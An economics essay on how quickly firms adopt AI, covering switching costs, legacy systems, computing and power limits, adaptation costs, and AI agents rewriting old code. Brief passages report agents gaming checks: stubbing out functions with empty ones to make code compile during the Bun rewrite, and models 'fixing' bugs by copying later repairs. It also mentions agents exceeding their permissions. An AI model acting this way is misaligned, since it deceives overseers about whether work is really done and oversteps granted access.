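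Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found more persistence on another platform, AI Ping, in the last quarter of 2025. They studied open-weight models, which any company can run because the developers publish the trained model. Customers kept using Qwen2.5-72B after its developer had released newer versions. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that has passed a customer's tests can remain a safe choice when a nominally stronger one appears. Their data cover only one quarter, so they don't show how long customers keep using an older model. Unlike a factory owner, who could keep running old shafts for as long as he liked, an API customer can use an old model only while some company offers it. The supplier of a closed model can withdraw it, so the customer may not get to decide when to switch.

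Changing suppliers is harder than upgrading. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey in which 66 percent of enterprise teams had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier within a year, while only 11 percent had changed supplier. Each additional supplier requires its own security review, billing system and usage records. A large enough price difference can outweigh this extra work, at least for OpenRouter's customers. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025, but by July 2026 closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled 23 percent. These figures cover slightly different groups of models, and use of the American laboratories' models kept rising in absolute terms, but most of the growth went elsewhere.

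Even when customers switch models quickly, most of their work may not go to the best ones. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used models close to the frontier, while translation and role-play mostly went to much weaker ones. The investor Tunguz (2026) estimates that 84 percent of OpenRouter tokens go to models that are not state of the art. Customers often have no reason to pay for more ability than a task needs.

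Narayanan and Kapoor warn against equating access to AI with its use. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. Instant delivery, they argue, removes only one of many steps to adoption. Their example also shows that a supplier can increase use without customers having to install anything. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between models automatically.

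### The replacement rule for a rented technology

The rule that told a factory owner when to scrap a steam plant also works for rented AI, with a usage fee and an integration cost in place of the capital cost. A firm keeps its old process as long as

running cost of old process < running cost of new process + usage fee + yearly share of integration cost.

Suppose an office process costs 100 a year. With AI, it would cost 70 for staff and everything else, plus 5 in usage fees. The firm would also spend 120 once to connect the model to its records, test it and write new procedures. That work would stay useful for three years, which adds 40 a year. The total is 115, so the firm should keep the old process. It should keep it even if the supplier charges no usage fees, because the total would still be 110. If the one-time cost fell by half and the fees stayed at 5, the total would be 95, and the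 firm should switch.

A firm that has already switched makes a different calculation when a better model arrives. It now pays 75 a year, made up of a fee of 5 and other costs of 70, and it can't recover what it spent on integration. If the new model has the same fee but cuts the other costs to 60, and testing it costs 6, the firm will pay 71 in the first year and 65 a year after that, so it should upgrade at once. Epoch AI's evidence is about firms that have already switched. It shows how quickly they replace one model with another, but not how quickly firms replace an old process with a model.

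Integration also favours large firms. An insurer with ten times as many letters as a small rival might save ten times as much while paying about the same for the connection, so it could profitably adopt AI years earlier. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop for economists, reports that the large fixed costs of AI drive firms' decisions to automate.

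Rapid progress can be a reason to wait. Suppose integration would cost 60 now but 30 next year because the tools for it are improving. A firm that waits gives up 25 in savings this year but spends 30 less on integration, so it comes out ahead by 5. Factory owners had a similar reason to wait while technology improved, but they also faced the risk that a motor bought too early might become obsolete. A firm that rents an AI model can switch to another one later.

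### Old software is installed equipment too

The insurer's claims program could send a letter to a model because somebody had already stored the letter as text and the program could send requests over the internet. Many organisations have older systems that hold no such text and cannot send such requests. They paid for these systems long ago and depend on them every day, so the systems can delay a new technology much as shafts and belts did.

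American air traffic control is a well-documented and rather extreme case. Krause (2025) describes it in *Air Traffic Control*, testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. In January 2023, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded all departing flights for about two hours after an outage in a system over 30 years old that sends notices to aircrew. The agency then assessed its 138 air traffic control systems and judged 51 unsustainable and 54 potentially so. Of those 105 systems, 73 had been deployed more than 20 years earlier, including 40 deployed more than 30 years earlier and six more than 60.

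In 2003, Congress told the FAA to plan a new air traffic control system called NextGen, which the agency meant to finish by 2025. By November 2023, the FAA had spent over $14 billion and did not expect to finish before 2030. In May 2024, GAO singled out 17 of the FAA's old systems as especially concerning. Planned replacements for 13 of them were at least six years away, and the other four had no replacement project under way.

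Some of the reasons the FAA is slow to replace its systems have little to do with how hard the software is to write. Controllers handle more than 45,000 flights a day, so the FAA can't shut down the old system while it installs a new one. The systems also depend on each other, so a delay in one delays the rest. For the 11 projects in GAO's sample that needed an approved baseline for cost, schedule and performance, the FAA took an average of four years and seven months to set one. Airlines also have to buy equipment for their aircraft. At some busy airports, planes with advanced navigation gain little from it when other planes lack it, because controllers must use procedures that work for all of them.

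Funding is also part of the problem. The replacement rule assumes that an owner who would save by replacing a plant can raise the money to do so, but the FAA depends on what Congress gives it each year. In the Washington Examiner's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul needs additional $20 billion*, the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, says that maintaining old systems uses up most of the roughly $4 billion a year meant for modernisation. The agency may therefore keep an expensive system that any private owner with access to credit would scrap.

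Other federal agencies have similar trouble. In 2019 GAO named ten critical old systems that most needed replacing, and by February 2025 agencies had replaced three. Agencies typically spend about 80 percent of their technology budgets operating and maintaining what they already have. FedScoop reports that some Treasury systems use programming languages, such as COBOL, that fewer and fewer people know.

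If an AI supplier offered the FAA its latest model tomorrow, the agency could use it to draft letters that afternoon. But it could not use the model to space arriving aircraft until it had connected the model to radar data, shown that the connection was safe and trained the controllers. Most firms have easier problems because they can work on a system over a weekend, borrow money and adopt AI one department at a time. AI that rewrites old software may also lower the cost for all of them. But they still have to move or connect their records before a model can use those records.

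### Cloud computing was rented as well

Cloud computing is a useful precedent because it also let firms rent over the internet what they previously had to buy. Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in 2006. Eurostat surveys of European Union firms with at least ten employees found that just under a fifth bought any cloud service in 2014 and 45 percent did in 2023, including firms that bought only email. In 2023, the figure was about 78 percent for large firms and 42 percent for small ones. More than half of firms therefore still bought no cloud services 17 years after Amazon began offering them.

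Even a willing and skilled firm can need years to replace its systems. Netflix decided to move to Amazon's cloud after a database failure in August 2008 stopped it from shipping DVDs for three days, and it finished in January 2016. Yury Izrailevsky explains in the company's 2016 account, *Completing the Netflix Cloud Migration*, that copying the old systems across unchanged would have been quicker but would have kept their weaknesses, so Netflix rebuilt nearly everything. As with the choice between group drive and unit drive in factories, the better option took longer.

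Firms that moved to cloud computing had to give up servers they had already paid for, and the rented ones did much the same work. A firm adopting a language model usually has no such equipment to write off, because the model does work that no machine in the office did before. The process it replaces consists mainly of people and habits.

Adoption can be very fast when AI doesn't have to be connected to other systems. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Middlebury College in Vermont and found that over 80 percent used generative AI for academic work within about two years of ChatGPT's release. They attribute this partly to the fact that students already owned the devices they needed and could use the tools for free. A chatbot can also explain a theorem to a student without access to the college's records. For uses that depend on a firm's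 own data, the adoption of cloud computing is probably a better guide than the adoption of AI by students.

### What suppliers have to build

A few large companies now buy the computers that customers no longer buy. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds up the four companies' investment plans after their first-quarter results. The total is 77 percent more than they invested in 2025. Some of the money goes to things like Amazon's warehouses, but most of the increase is for AI.

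The chips themselves do not last long. Amazon now assumes that some of its servers will last five years instead of six, citing the pace of AI development as a reason. This is an accounting estimate, and a chip may keep working long after its owner has written it off. But if a data centre can get no more electricity, a working chip uses power that could run a better one. If new chips produced three times as many tokens per watt, an owner who kept the old ones would lose two-thirds of what the site could produce, so scrapping them early may be more profitable. Factory owners rarely faced this problem, because an old steam plant didn't use electricity that its replacement needed.

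Buildings and power lines take longer to build than chips. The International Energy Agency (2025) estimates in *Energy and AI* that a data centre takes two to three years to build, and that a new transmission line in advanced economies takes four to eight. Suppliers can sometimes build faster. Elon Musk's company xAI set up its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024 by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines.

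The American grid is already under strain. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, holds an annual auction to pay power plants to be available in a future year. Its December 2025 auction fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target for 2027–28, largely because of expected demand from data centres. In January 2026 the White House and several governors urged PJM to hold a special auction in which technology companies would pay for new power plants.

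Memory has also become scarce. A chip needs very fast memory beside it to hold the model and the text that each agent is working on, so the amount of memory limits how many agents the chip can serve. SK Hynix, a leading maker, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire 2026 output. In early 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by more than half in a single quarter. Another maker, Micron, broke ground on a factory in Idaho in 2022 and expected its first output in mid-2027. Because manufacturers are shifting production to AI, the shortage has also slightly raised the price of customers' own computers.

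### How many agents one data centre could run

A rough calculation can show whether these limits matter. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026), also from Epoch AI, ranks xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest working site, at about 946 megawatts. A cabinet of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips draws about 120 kilowatts. The other figures in the calculation are assumptions.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
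|---|---|---|
| Power for the site | 946 MW | Epoch AI |
| Site power per unit of computing power | 1.2 | Assumed |
| Power per chip | 1.67 kW | 120 kW for 72 Nvidia chips |
| Share of chips serving customers | one half | Assumed; the rest train models or stand idle |
| Tokens written per chip | 1,000 a second | Assumed |
| Tokens written per agent | 50 a second | Assumed |

Dividing 946 megawatts by 1.2 leaves about 788 megawatts for the computers, enough for roughly 473,000 chips. Half of the chips serve customers, and each can run 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 agents. The site could therefore run about 4.7 million agents at once.

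The number of tokens per chip is the least certain figure. It depends on the model's size and how much input the agents process, and customers on OpenRouter in early 2025 sent about 13 tokens for every token a model generated. If a chip could generate only 200 tokens a second under that load, the site would run fewer than a million agents. These agents are also not equivalent to workers, because the calculation does not consider what they can do.

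The number of jobs that can be done remotely gives a sense of what demand might look like. *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimates that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home, or roughly 60 million of about 160 million jobs. Giving each of these workers one agent that ran all the time would take 12 gigawatts, or about 13 sites like Colossus 2. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion, so the total would be $600 billion to $720 billion, close to what the four companies planned to invest in 2026. Ten agents per worker would need 120 gigawatts, about a quarter of the country's average electricity use. With the slower chips, they would need 600 gigawatts, more than the whole country uses on average.

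Capacity is therefore unlikely to stop office workers from having an AI assistant, but it could well limit how many agents firms can leave running all day. More efficient chips and smaller models would raise that number, while agents that read and write more would lower it.

### One shortage for every field

How long a factory waited depended largely on the age of its plant, but a shortage of AI capacity affects all fields together because they rent from the same pool. Suppose programmers would pay up to $20 an hour for each of 2 million agents, insurers up to $5 for another 2 million, and schools up to $1 for 2 million more. If suppliers can run only 3 million agents, the price will settle at about $5. Programmers will get all they want, insurers half, and schools none. Once suppliers can run a little over 6 million, the price can fall below $1, and schools can rent all the agents they want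 without building anything themselves.

A shared shortage thus limits total use and leads the fields that gain most per token to adopt AI first, regardless of how old their equipment is. The resulting gaps between fields should last only as long as the shortage, which will probably be years rather than decades.

Real markets are more complicated than the example. Demirer and colleagues found that the prices of closed models rarely change after release, so in a shortage suppliers are likely to limit how much each customer can use or reserve their best models for some customers. Schools could also buy weaker models. The lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. A field that can't afford the best models may get similar ability a year or two later for a small fraction of the price.

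### Work that needs a body

Renting a model does not help much when the work consists of lifting a patient or fitting a pipe. Dingel and Neiman estimate that 37 percent of American jobs can be done entirely from home and that these jobs earn 46 percent of wages, so the remaining jobs earn a little over half. This split is only a rough guide to what AI can do without robots. A nurse can't work entirely from home but writes notes that a model could draft, and a manager who could work from home may rely on walking through a warehouse. But anyone who wants AI to do the physical part must buy a robot. AI then becomes an embodied technology again, and the replacement rule has to include the full capital cost.

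Robots are still few compared with workers. *World Robotics 2025* (International Federation of Robotics, 2025) reports that 542,000 industrial robots were installed worldwide in 2024 and about 4.7 million were in use. Most are arms that weld, lift or assemble in a fixed place. Humanoid robots, which might fit into workplaces built for people, are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimates that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025.

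Deployment has also fallen behind plans. In January 2025 Elon Musk said that Tesla intended to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year and expected several thousand to be doing useful work by year-end. A year later he said that Tesla's factories were not yet using them in any material way.

Suppose that humanoid robots could do all the physical work in the roughly 100 million American jobs that people cannot do from home, that each job needed one robot, and that no robots wore out. If shipments doubled every year from 13,000 in 2025 and all of them went to the United States, there would be enough robots by 2037. If shipments doubled every two years, it would take until 2048. A robot that worked three shifts could cover more than one job, which would shorten the wait by a year or two in the first case and by about three years in the second.

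Once installed, a robot with good enough cameras, hands and motors could receive a better model over the internet overnight, as the insurer does by changing a line of text. Many of the 4.7 million industrial robots now in use lack the sensors or range of movement to benefit, so their owners would first have to decide whether to scrap machines that still work.

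## Fitting a general model to each field's work

Once a firm has access to a model, somebody still has to fit it to the work. With electric motors, toolmakers had to redesign their lathes, and textile mills needed motors that gave off no sparks. AI needed similar fitting until a few years ago. A firm that wanted software to inspect bread usually had to train it on pictures of bread. A language model takes instructions in plain English, so the same model can summarise a claim letter for an insurer and check a lease for a landlord. This removes much of the work of adaptation, but models are still better at some fields' work than at others', and many jobs depend on things nobody has written down.

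### What a custom system cost

The most detailed estimate of the old cost comes from computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, searched a US government database of almost 20,000 work tasks and found 414 in private business that consist of looking at something, such as checking that a tray holds the right items. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a worker had to be. They used the answers to estimate how many labelled images a system would need, and added the cost of engineers and computing. They then compared the system's total cost over five years with the pay of the workers it would replace, in firms of every size.

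Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, reports that 80 percent of vision tasks were technically feasible to automate, but only 23 percent of the pay for vision tasks went to work that was also worth automating. Last-mile costs explained the gap. The study estimated that engineering one system cost $1,765,000 up front and $242,840 a year in maintenance, excluding data. By the study's formula, halving the number of mistakes takes roughly 300 times as many labelled images, so automation cost far more in fields that tolerated few errors.

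These engineering costs are uncertain because they come from a single project, which forecast a series of numbers and did not involve images. The main result is more robust. When the researchers varied their cost assumptions one at a time, including cutting engineering costs to a fifth, the share worth automating never rose above 33 percent.

### The smallest firm that gains

The study's own example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. A system that did the checking would save $2,880 per baker, or $14,400 in all, which would not even pay for its maintenance. Ignoring interest, the smallest firm that gains from a system has

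(set-up cost ÷ years of use + yearly upkeep) ÷ yearly saving per worker

workers doing the task. The table applies this to bakeries, with five years of use and nothing for data or computing.

| Engineering costs | Set-up | Yearly upkeep | Fewest bakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | $1,765,000 | $242,840 | 207 |
| Set-up ten times cheaper | $176,500 | $242,840 | 97 |
| Both ten times cheaper | $176,500 | $24,284 | 21 |

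If the whole cost of the system falls tenfold, a bakery a tenth of the size can adopt it. If only the set-up gets cheaper, upkeep soon becomes the obstacle. Even if set-up were free, a bakery would need at least 85 bakers to justify the system. Svanberg and colleagues tested a similar case, a "bare-bones" system with free data and computing that cost $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. The share of pay worth automating rose only from 23 to 49 percent, because so much of the work is spread in small amounts across small firms.

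Last-mile costs therefore staggered adoption as well as delaying it. If the whole cost falls by 20 percent a year, a bakery with 21 bakers waits about ten years longer than one with 207. If the cost halves every year, the difference is a little over three years. Entire fields differ in the same way, since some consist mostly of large firms and others of small ones.

Firms can also divide the cost by sharing a system. The 2024 study found that if a single system for each task served the whole economy, work earning 88 percent of the pay would be worth automating. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) used a model in which firms can automate part of a task and leave the harder cases to people. They found that work earning about 11 percent of the pay was worth automating when each firm built its own system, and 96.7 percent when all the firms in a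 narrow industry shared one. Fields still differed, because some tasks are more complicated. Airport screeners sort images into 15 kinds at most, and firms in the model automated nearly all of that work. They automated less than half of the work of zoologists, who have to distinguish some 250 kinds of plant or animal.

Both results depend on easy sharing, which the 2024 study gives reasons to doubt. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images. Sellers have to win customers one at a time, and firms may refuse to hand over the data that a shared system needs.

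### What plain-language instructions changed

A general model is built for many users, and its developer has already paid for most of the training. To try it, a bakery manager photographs some flour and asks the model to reject any with insects, mould or damp clumps. She might attach a few pictures of good and bad flour. If the model rejects good flour, she rewords the instruction and tries again that afternoon. With the older kind of system, an engineer would have needed to collect more labelled pictures and retrain the system.

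If a camera, a connection to the bakery's stock records and some testing cost $10,000, and upkeep and usage fees came to $4,000 a year, a bakery with three bakers would gain by the same formula. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a cost that ruled out nearly every bakery could become minor. The saving may still be hard to collect, because six percent of five bakers' time is three-tenths of one job, spread over the week in moments too short to use for much else.

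Testing doesn't get cheaper in the same way. To be 95 percent confident that a model makes fewer than one mistake in 100, the manager needs it to get about 300 photographs in a row right, and somebody has to know the right answer for each. If the limit is one mistake in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 photographs. At a minute each, that takes 500 hours, or $12,000 at a baker's wage, which is more than the rest of the set-up costs. A bakery can probably accept the looser limit, but a hospital pharmacy may not. Adapting a model with plain-language instructions is therefore cheapest in fields where mistakes matter least, so part of the old difference between fields remains.

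In the 2024 study, the researchers expected language models to transfer between settings better than vision models, but they also expected firms to go on training models on specialised knowledge. One case was a manufacturer that wanted software to recognise its parts in customers' photographs of broken ones. The researchers thought it unlikely that the developer of a general model would ever have enough data to label every firm's products. This objection is weaker now that a firm can attach pages of its catalogue to a request. The model doesn't need to have been trained on the parts if it can compare a photograph with the catalogue, although the firm would have to test whether it can tell two similar brackets apart.

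### Why models are better at some fields' work

Developers improve their models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. The model learns nothing from a task if its attempts all fail or all succeed. In programming, the task might be to fix a bug, and the grader can run the program's tests. Because the grader must score many attempts, the method works best where a computer can tell good work from bad easily and reliably. It is much harder to grade advice to a grieving client, or a plan whose results will not be known for three years.

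Even simple graders go wrong. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers, and report that models sometimes "fix" a bug by looking up the repair in a later version of the program. Interviewees said a training task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Laboratories began with mathematics and programming and are now buying tasks in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One supplier said laboratories look for work that is valuable and easy to measure.

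This moves some of the last-mile cost from the customer to the developer, who can spread it over an entire occupation. Suppose a model needs 5,000 practice tasks to become good at an occupation's work, and each task costs $1,000, plus $2,400 for computing, an estimate that Barber and Denain cite. The total is $17 million, which is $17 per worker in an occupation with a million workers but $17,000 per worker in one with a thousand. A developer will usually start with the large occupation. The small one may have to wait, even if all its firms can already rent the model, unless skills the model learned elsewhere carry over.

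Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, estimate which occupations suit this kind of training. They had AI models rate 17,951 tasks on eight features, including whether a computer can check the result and simulate the setting, and scored tasks that need a body as zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, computer and mathematical occupations average 56.1, office support 53.2, business and finance 50.4 and construction 7.6. Some occupations that involve little text, such as running a power plant, also score high. Chief executives score low because their work is hard to simulate and judge. Three different AI models gave very similar rankings, but they may share misconceptions about work. The scores are estimates of how well a model could be trained, not of how well any model performs.

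They do not explain why programming is so far ahead, since office support scores almost as high. More likely, AI developers started with programming because they understood it, could test it easily and needed it themselves. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents mostly on software tasks, found in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers its tests unreliable beyond that length. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) finds that coding agents have improved faster than the earlier trend implied. If the recent trend continues, they will succeed half the time on week-long work tasks by about December 2026. The paper adds that success on such tasks does not mean an agent can build and maintain a whole product.

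Results in health care and finance look weaker. In *DAYJOB*, Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) gave agents 130 tasks written by professionals. The professionals estimated that the average task would take a person about 14 hours in health care and 17 in finance. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, fully passed 24.7 percent of its attempts in health care and 23.9 percent in finance. The median model passed 0.6 and 2.5 percent. The company behind the test, Surge AI, sells training data, so it has an interest in showing developers what their models cannot do.

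The gap with programming is smaller than these figures suggest, because an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and the typical task has around 50. An agent that met each one 97 percent of the time would meet all 50 only about 22 percent of the time, if its mistakes were independent. When attempts were allowed to miss a tenth of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate was 62.4 percent in health care and 58.3 percent in finance. But some criteria matter more than others, so an attempt can meet nine-tenths of them and still get the main decision wrong.

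Progress has been fast but has differed between fields. Claude Opus 5, which was in use two months before Opus 5.5, passed 8.4 percent of attempts in health care and 11.3 percent in finance. GPT-6 Astra passed 21.5 percent in finance, close to Opus 5.5, but less than half as many as Opus 5.5 in health care. A bank and a hospital could therefore reasonably disagree about which developer has the better model, and a hospital that judged AI by a model that does poorly in health care could delay using it for no good reason.

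*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that capability is not so uneven across fields. Experienced workers rated the answers of 41 models to more than 6,000 kinds of task that consist at least partly of text. Averaged across the models, they judged 49.8 percent of answers in legal work good enough to use without editing, compared with 69.0 percent, the highest share, for the written side of installation, maintenance and repair. Newer models did better on both short and long tasks, and the success rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. At that pace, legal work would reach 69 percent in about two years, so differences in capability alone would cause only a short lag between fields.

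The models in that study date from the third quarter of 2025 or earlier, and the researchers had already removed tasks where a language model seemed unlikely to save time. They also gave each model a self-contained task, whereas an agent in *DAYJOB* gets a short request and a folder of files and has to work out what matters. Both results could well be right. Models may be fairly good at most fields' written work when the task is fully explained, but much less reliable when they have to find out for themselves what the work requires.

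### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's recent work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks the reply misses what makes the biologist valuable. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and training a model on them would solve only one small part of her job. She would need another model for the next part, and so on through a hundred small judgements that change from day to day.

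If judging dots takes her an hour a week, at $50 an hour, a perfect system would save about $2,500 a year. By the formula for bakeries, a custom system that cost $50,000 to build and lasted five years would lose money even with no upkeep. Other laboratories couldn't share the cost, because their slides would look different. Many jobs consist largely of tasks like this, which are too small and too specific to one workplace for anyone to pay to train a separate system.

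Patel's example is less convincing if nobody has to train a model. The biologist could attach 20 slides she has already labelled, add a note about the stain, and ask about the next slide. Success depends on how well the model interprets images and whether she can explain what she looks for. Experts often can't fully explain how they recognise something, but past cases sometimes show what an explanation leaves out.

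Agents can now use much of the local knowledge that organisations have written down. In one task described by Finley and colleagues, a coworker asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out that day. The folder contains 13 files, including the firm's pricing rules, emails and pictures of price screens. One screen shows a share price in South African cents, but somebody entered it as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. The best models get most of the points right in most attempts at tasks like this, without asking anyone a question. They sometimes fail because they accept a statement in the request that the files contradict, as a new employee might.

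The test is easier than a real office in one way, because its reviewers checked that the files contained everything an agent needed, whereas a real firm's files leave out the unwritten habits that Mollick pointed to. But the test did not let agents ask for clarification. An agent in a real office could ask a colleague, though the answer would help with later work only if the agent remembered it.

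Some employers are trying to record how people work without anyone having to describe it in writing. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a report that Meta has begun capturing its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train agents. Such recordings could show that staff always open a second spreadsheet before approving a payment, but perhaps not why. They would miss anything that happens away from a computer, such as in a corridor or at a laboratory bench.

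An agent has two main ways to keep what it learns on the job. The software around the model can save notes and show them to the model next time, or the developer can train the model further on its experience. Notes are cheap and already in use, and they suit rules that people can put into words, such as "ignore dark specks that have no nucleus". Further training might also teach a skill that nobody can put into words, but training a separate version for each customer would bring back the old cost of custom systems. One version for everyone would be cheaper, but a law firm might object if lessons from its cases improved the model that its rivals rent.

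Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) survey research on agents that do office and professional work. Their paper, *Work Agents*, describes coding agents that can already continue a job over several days and sessions, but it lists memory, adaptation and learning from experience among the problems for future research. Patel thought human-level learning was still years away but expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning.

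How long lessons stay useful also matters. Suppose the biologist spends 20 hours teaching an agent to judge her slides, and it then saves her an hour a week. She gets her time back after 20 weeks, but not if her laboratory changes its stain every three months and she has to start again each time. A human technician might also need 20 hours of teaching at first, but would probably adapt to each new stain in an afternoon.

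## Whether AI systems can do their own integration work

When factories switched to electric motors, engineers had to survey the floor, order machines and run the cables. An AI agent can do some of its own integration work, because it can read the manuals for a firm's old software and write new software that works with it. Integration is one of the main costs that remain when a firm rents a model, and that cost could fall quickly in every field if agents can do most of the work themselves.

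### What it takes to connect an agent

Suppose the insurer whose claims program already uses a model to summarise letters now wants an agent to settle small claims. Someone has to give the agent an account with permission to open claim files and, eventually, to pay money, and someone has to work out what the records mean and how staff really handle claims. Programmers then connect the agent to the claims, payments and email programs. If the claims program is too old to accept such connections, they have to rewrite or replace it first. They test the agent on past claims, and the heads of claims, security and compliance decide whether to approve it. Afterwards, someone has to keep it working whenever a form, the payments program or the model changes.

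Gaining access is the one integration step that an agent should not do for itself. It can fill in the request, but a firm that let agents set their own permissions would have no control over them. The 2026 incidents in which agents exceeded their permissions give firms good reason to grant access slowly and sparingly. However, this caution limits the work agents can do. For example, an agent with read-only access to claims cannot settle them.

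An agent can map a firm's records and procedures more easily when the firm has written them down. Agents can already work out a good deal from a folder of emails and spreadsheets, but they miss local knowledge that employees have never recorded.

Writing the connections has become easier, partly because of a common standard. If each AI product needs its own connection to each office program, a firm with 10 AI products and 40 office programs might need 400. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for describing to any model what data a program holds and what actions it allows. OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. If all the firm's software supports the protocol, the firm needs only 50 pieces of connecting software, one for each AI product and office program, and the maker of each can write its piece once for all customers. Writing one is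 a short, well-documented programming task, the kind that coding agents do best.

Moving old systems is much harder. It is also the step with the most detailed public evidence.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and developers download it over 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release each piece of memory themselves when the program no longer needs it. If they forget, the program leaks memory, and if they release the same piece twice, it can crash. Rust, another language, does most of this automatically and rejects many programs that handle memory incorrectly.

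*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's code from Zig to Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The post is therefore an AI supplier's account of its own product, although anyone can inspect Bun's code.

Sumner first spent about three hours with the model working out how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and the model wrote the answers down as a guide. Other agents traced how Bun used each piece of memory and recorded the results in a table. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and another made the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents ran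 at once and wrote 1,300 lines a minute.

None of the code worked at first, and the compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors. The agents divided up the errors and fixed them. They then ran Bun's tests, which make over a million checks, and corrected the code until every test passed on Windows, macOS and Linux.

Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and several times had to change how they worked. Two minutes into the main run, agents began to undo each other's unsaved work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, agents replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. He had the reviewing agents reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

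The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or about 31 cents a line. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and that his team would never have attempted it. If each engineer cost $200,000 a year, the agents cut the cost by a factor of three to four and the time by a factor of more than 30. Speed was probably the larger benefit, because a team cannot easily stop improving its product for a year.

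The port introduced 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before and then broke, and the team has fixed them all. One came from a line of code that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs it, but Rust leaves it out of the finished program, so the fault did not appear in the versions programmers use for testing. Users later found more problems. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 list 202 fixed issues, at least 14 of them regressions in 1.4.0, the first release in Rust. Some of the 14 may have come from other changes in that release.

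Outsiders have confirmed parts of the account. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, repeated a test in which the old version's memory use had passed 900 megabytes, and the Rust version peaked at about 118. The programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is strong evidence that Anthropic was using the new version.

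*What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* argues that other teams can repeat the rewrite if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, very thorough tests, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. A hospital or bank can find the money more easily than the engineer or the tests. The software that most delays such organisations is often so old that the people who wrote it have retired, and they may have left few tests.

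### Old code inside companies

Airbnb's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* (2025) describes replacing an outdated tool that nearly 3,500 test files depended on. The company's engineers estimated that doing this by hand would take a year and a half, but with a language model they finished in six weeks. A program sent each file to the model, ran the result and returned any errors for another try. This converted three-quarters of the files within four hours. Better instructions raised the share to 97 percent over the next few days, and engineers finished the remaining hundred or so files by hand. Engineers presumably spent most of the six weeks building the procedure and dealing with the hard cases. Airbnb does not sell language models, so it had less reason than a supplier to exaggerate the results.

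Google's software for advertisers stored many identification numbers in a format that could not hold values much above two billion, and the numbers were scattered through a vast amount of code. *Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google* (2025) covers 39 migrations by three developers over 12 months. The developers submitted 93,574 edits, of which the model wrote 69 percent, and they estimated that the work took half as long as earlier migrations by hand. The gain was much smaller than Bun's, partly because people still wrote the other 31 percent of the edits. If all edits take equally long by hand, writing that share limits the speedup to about three times, even if the model's edits take no time. The developers also had to review the model's edits.

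Both companies used models that are now well out of date, and current models would probably need less help. The companies' figures measure work done and time saved, but not defects found later.

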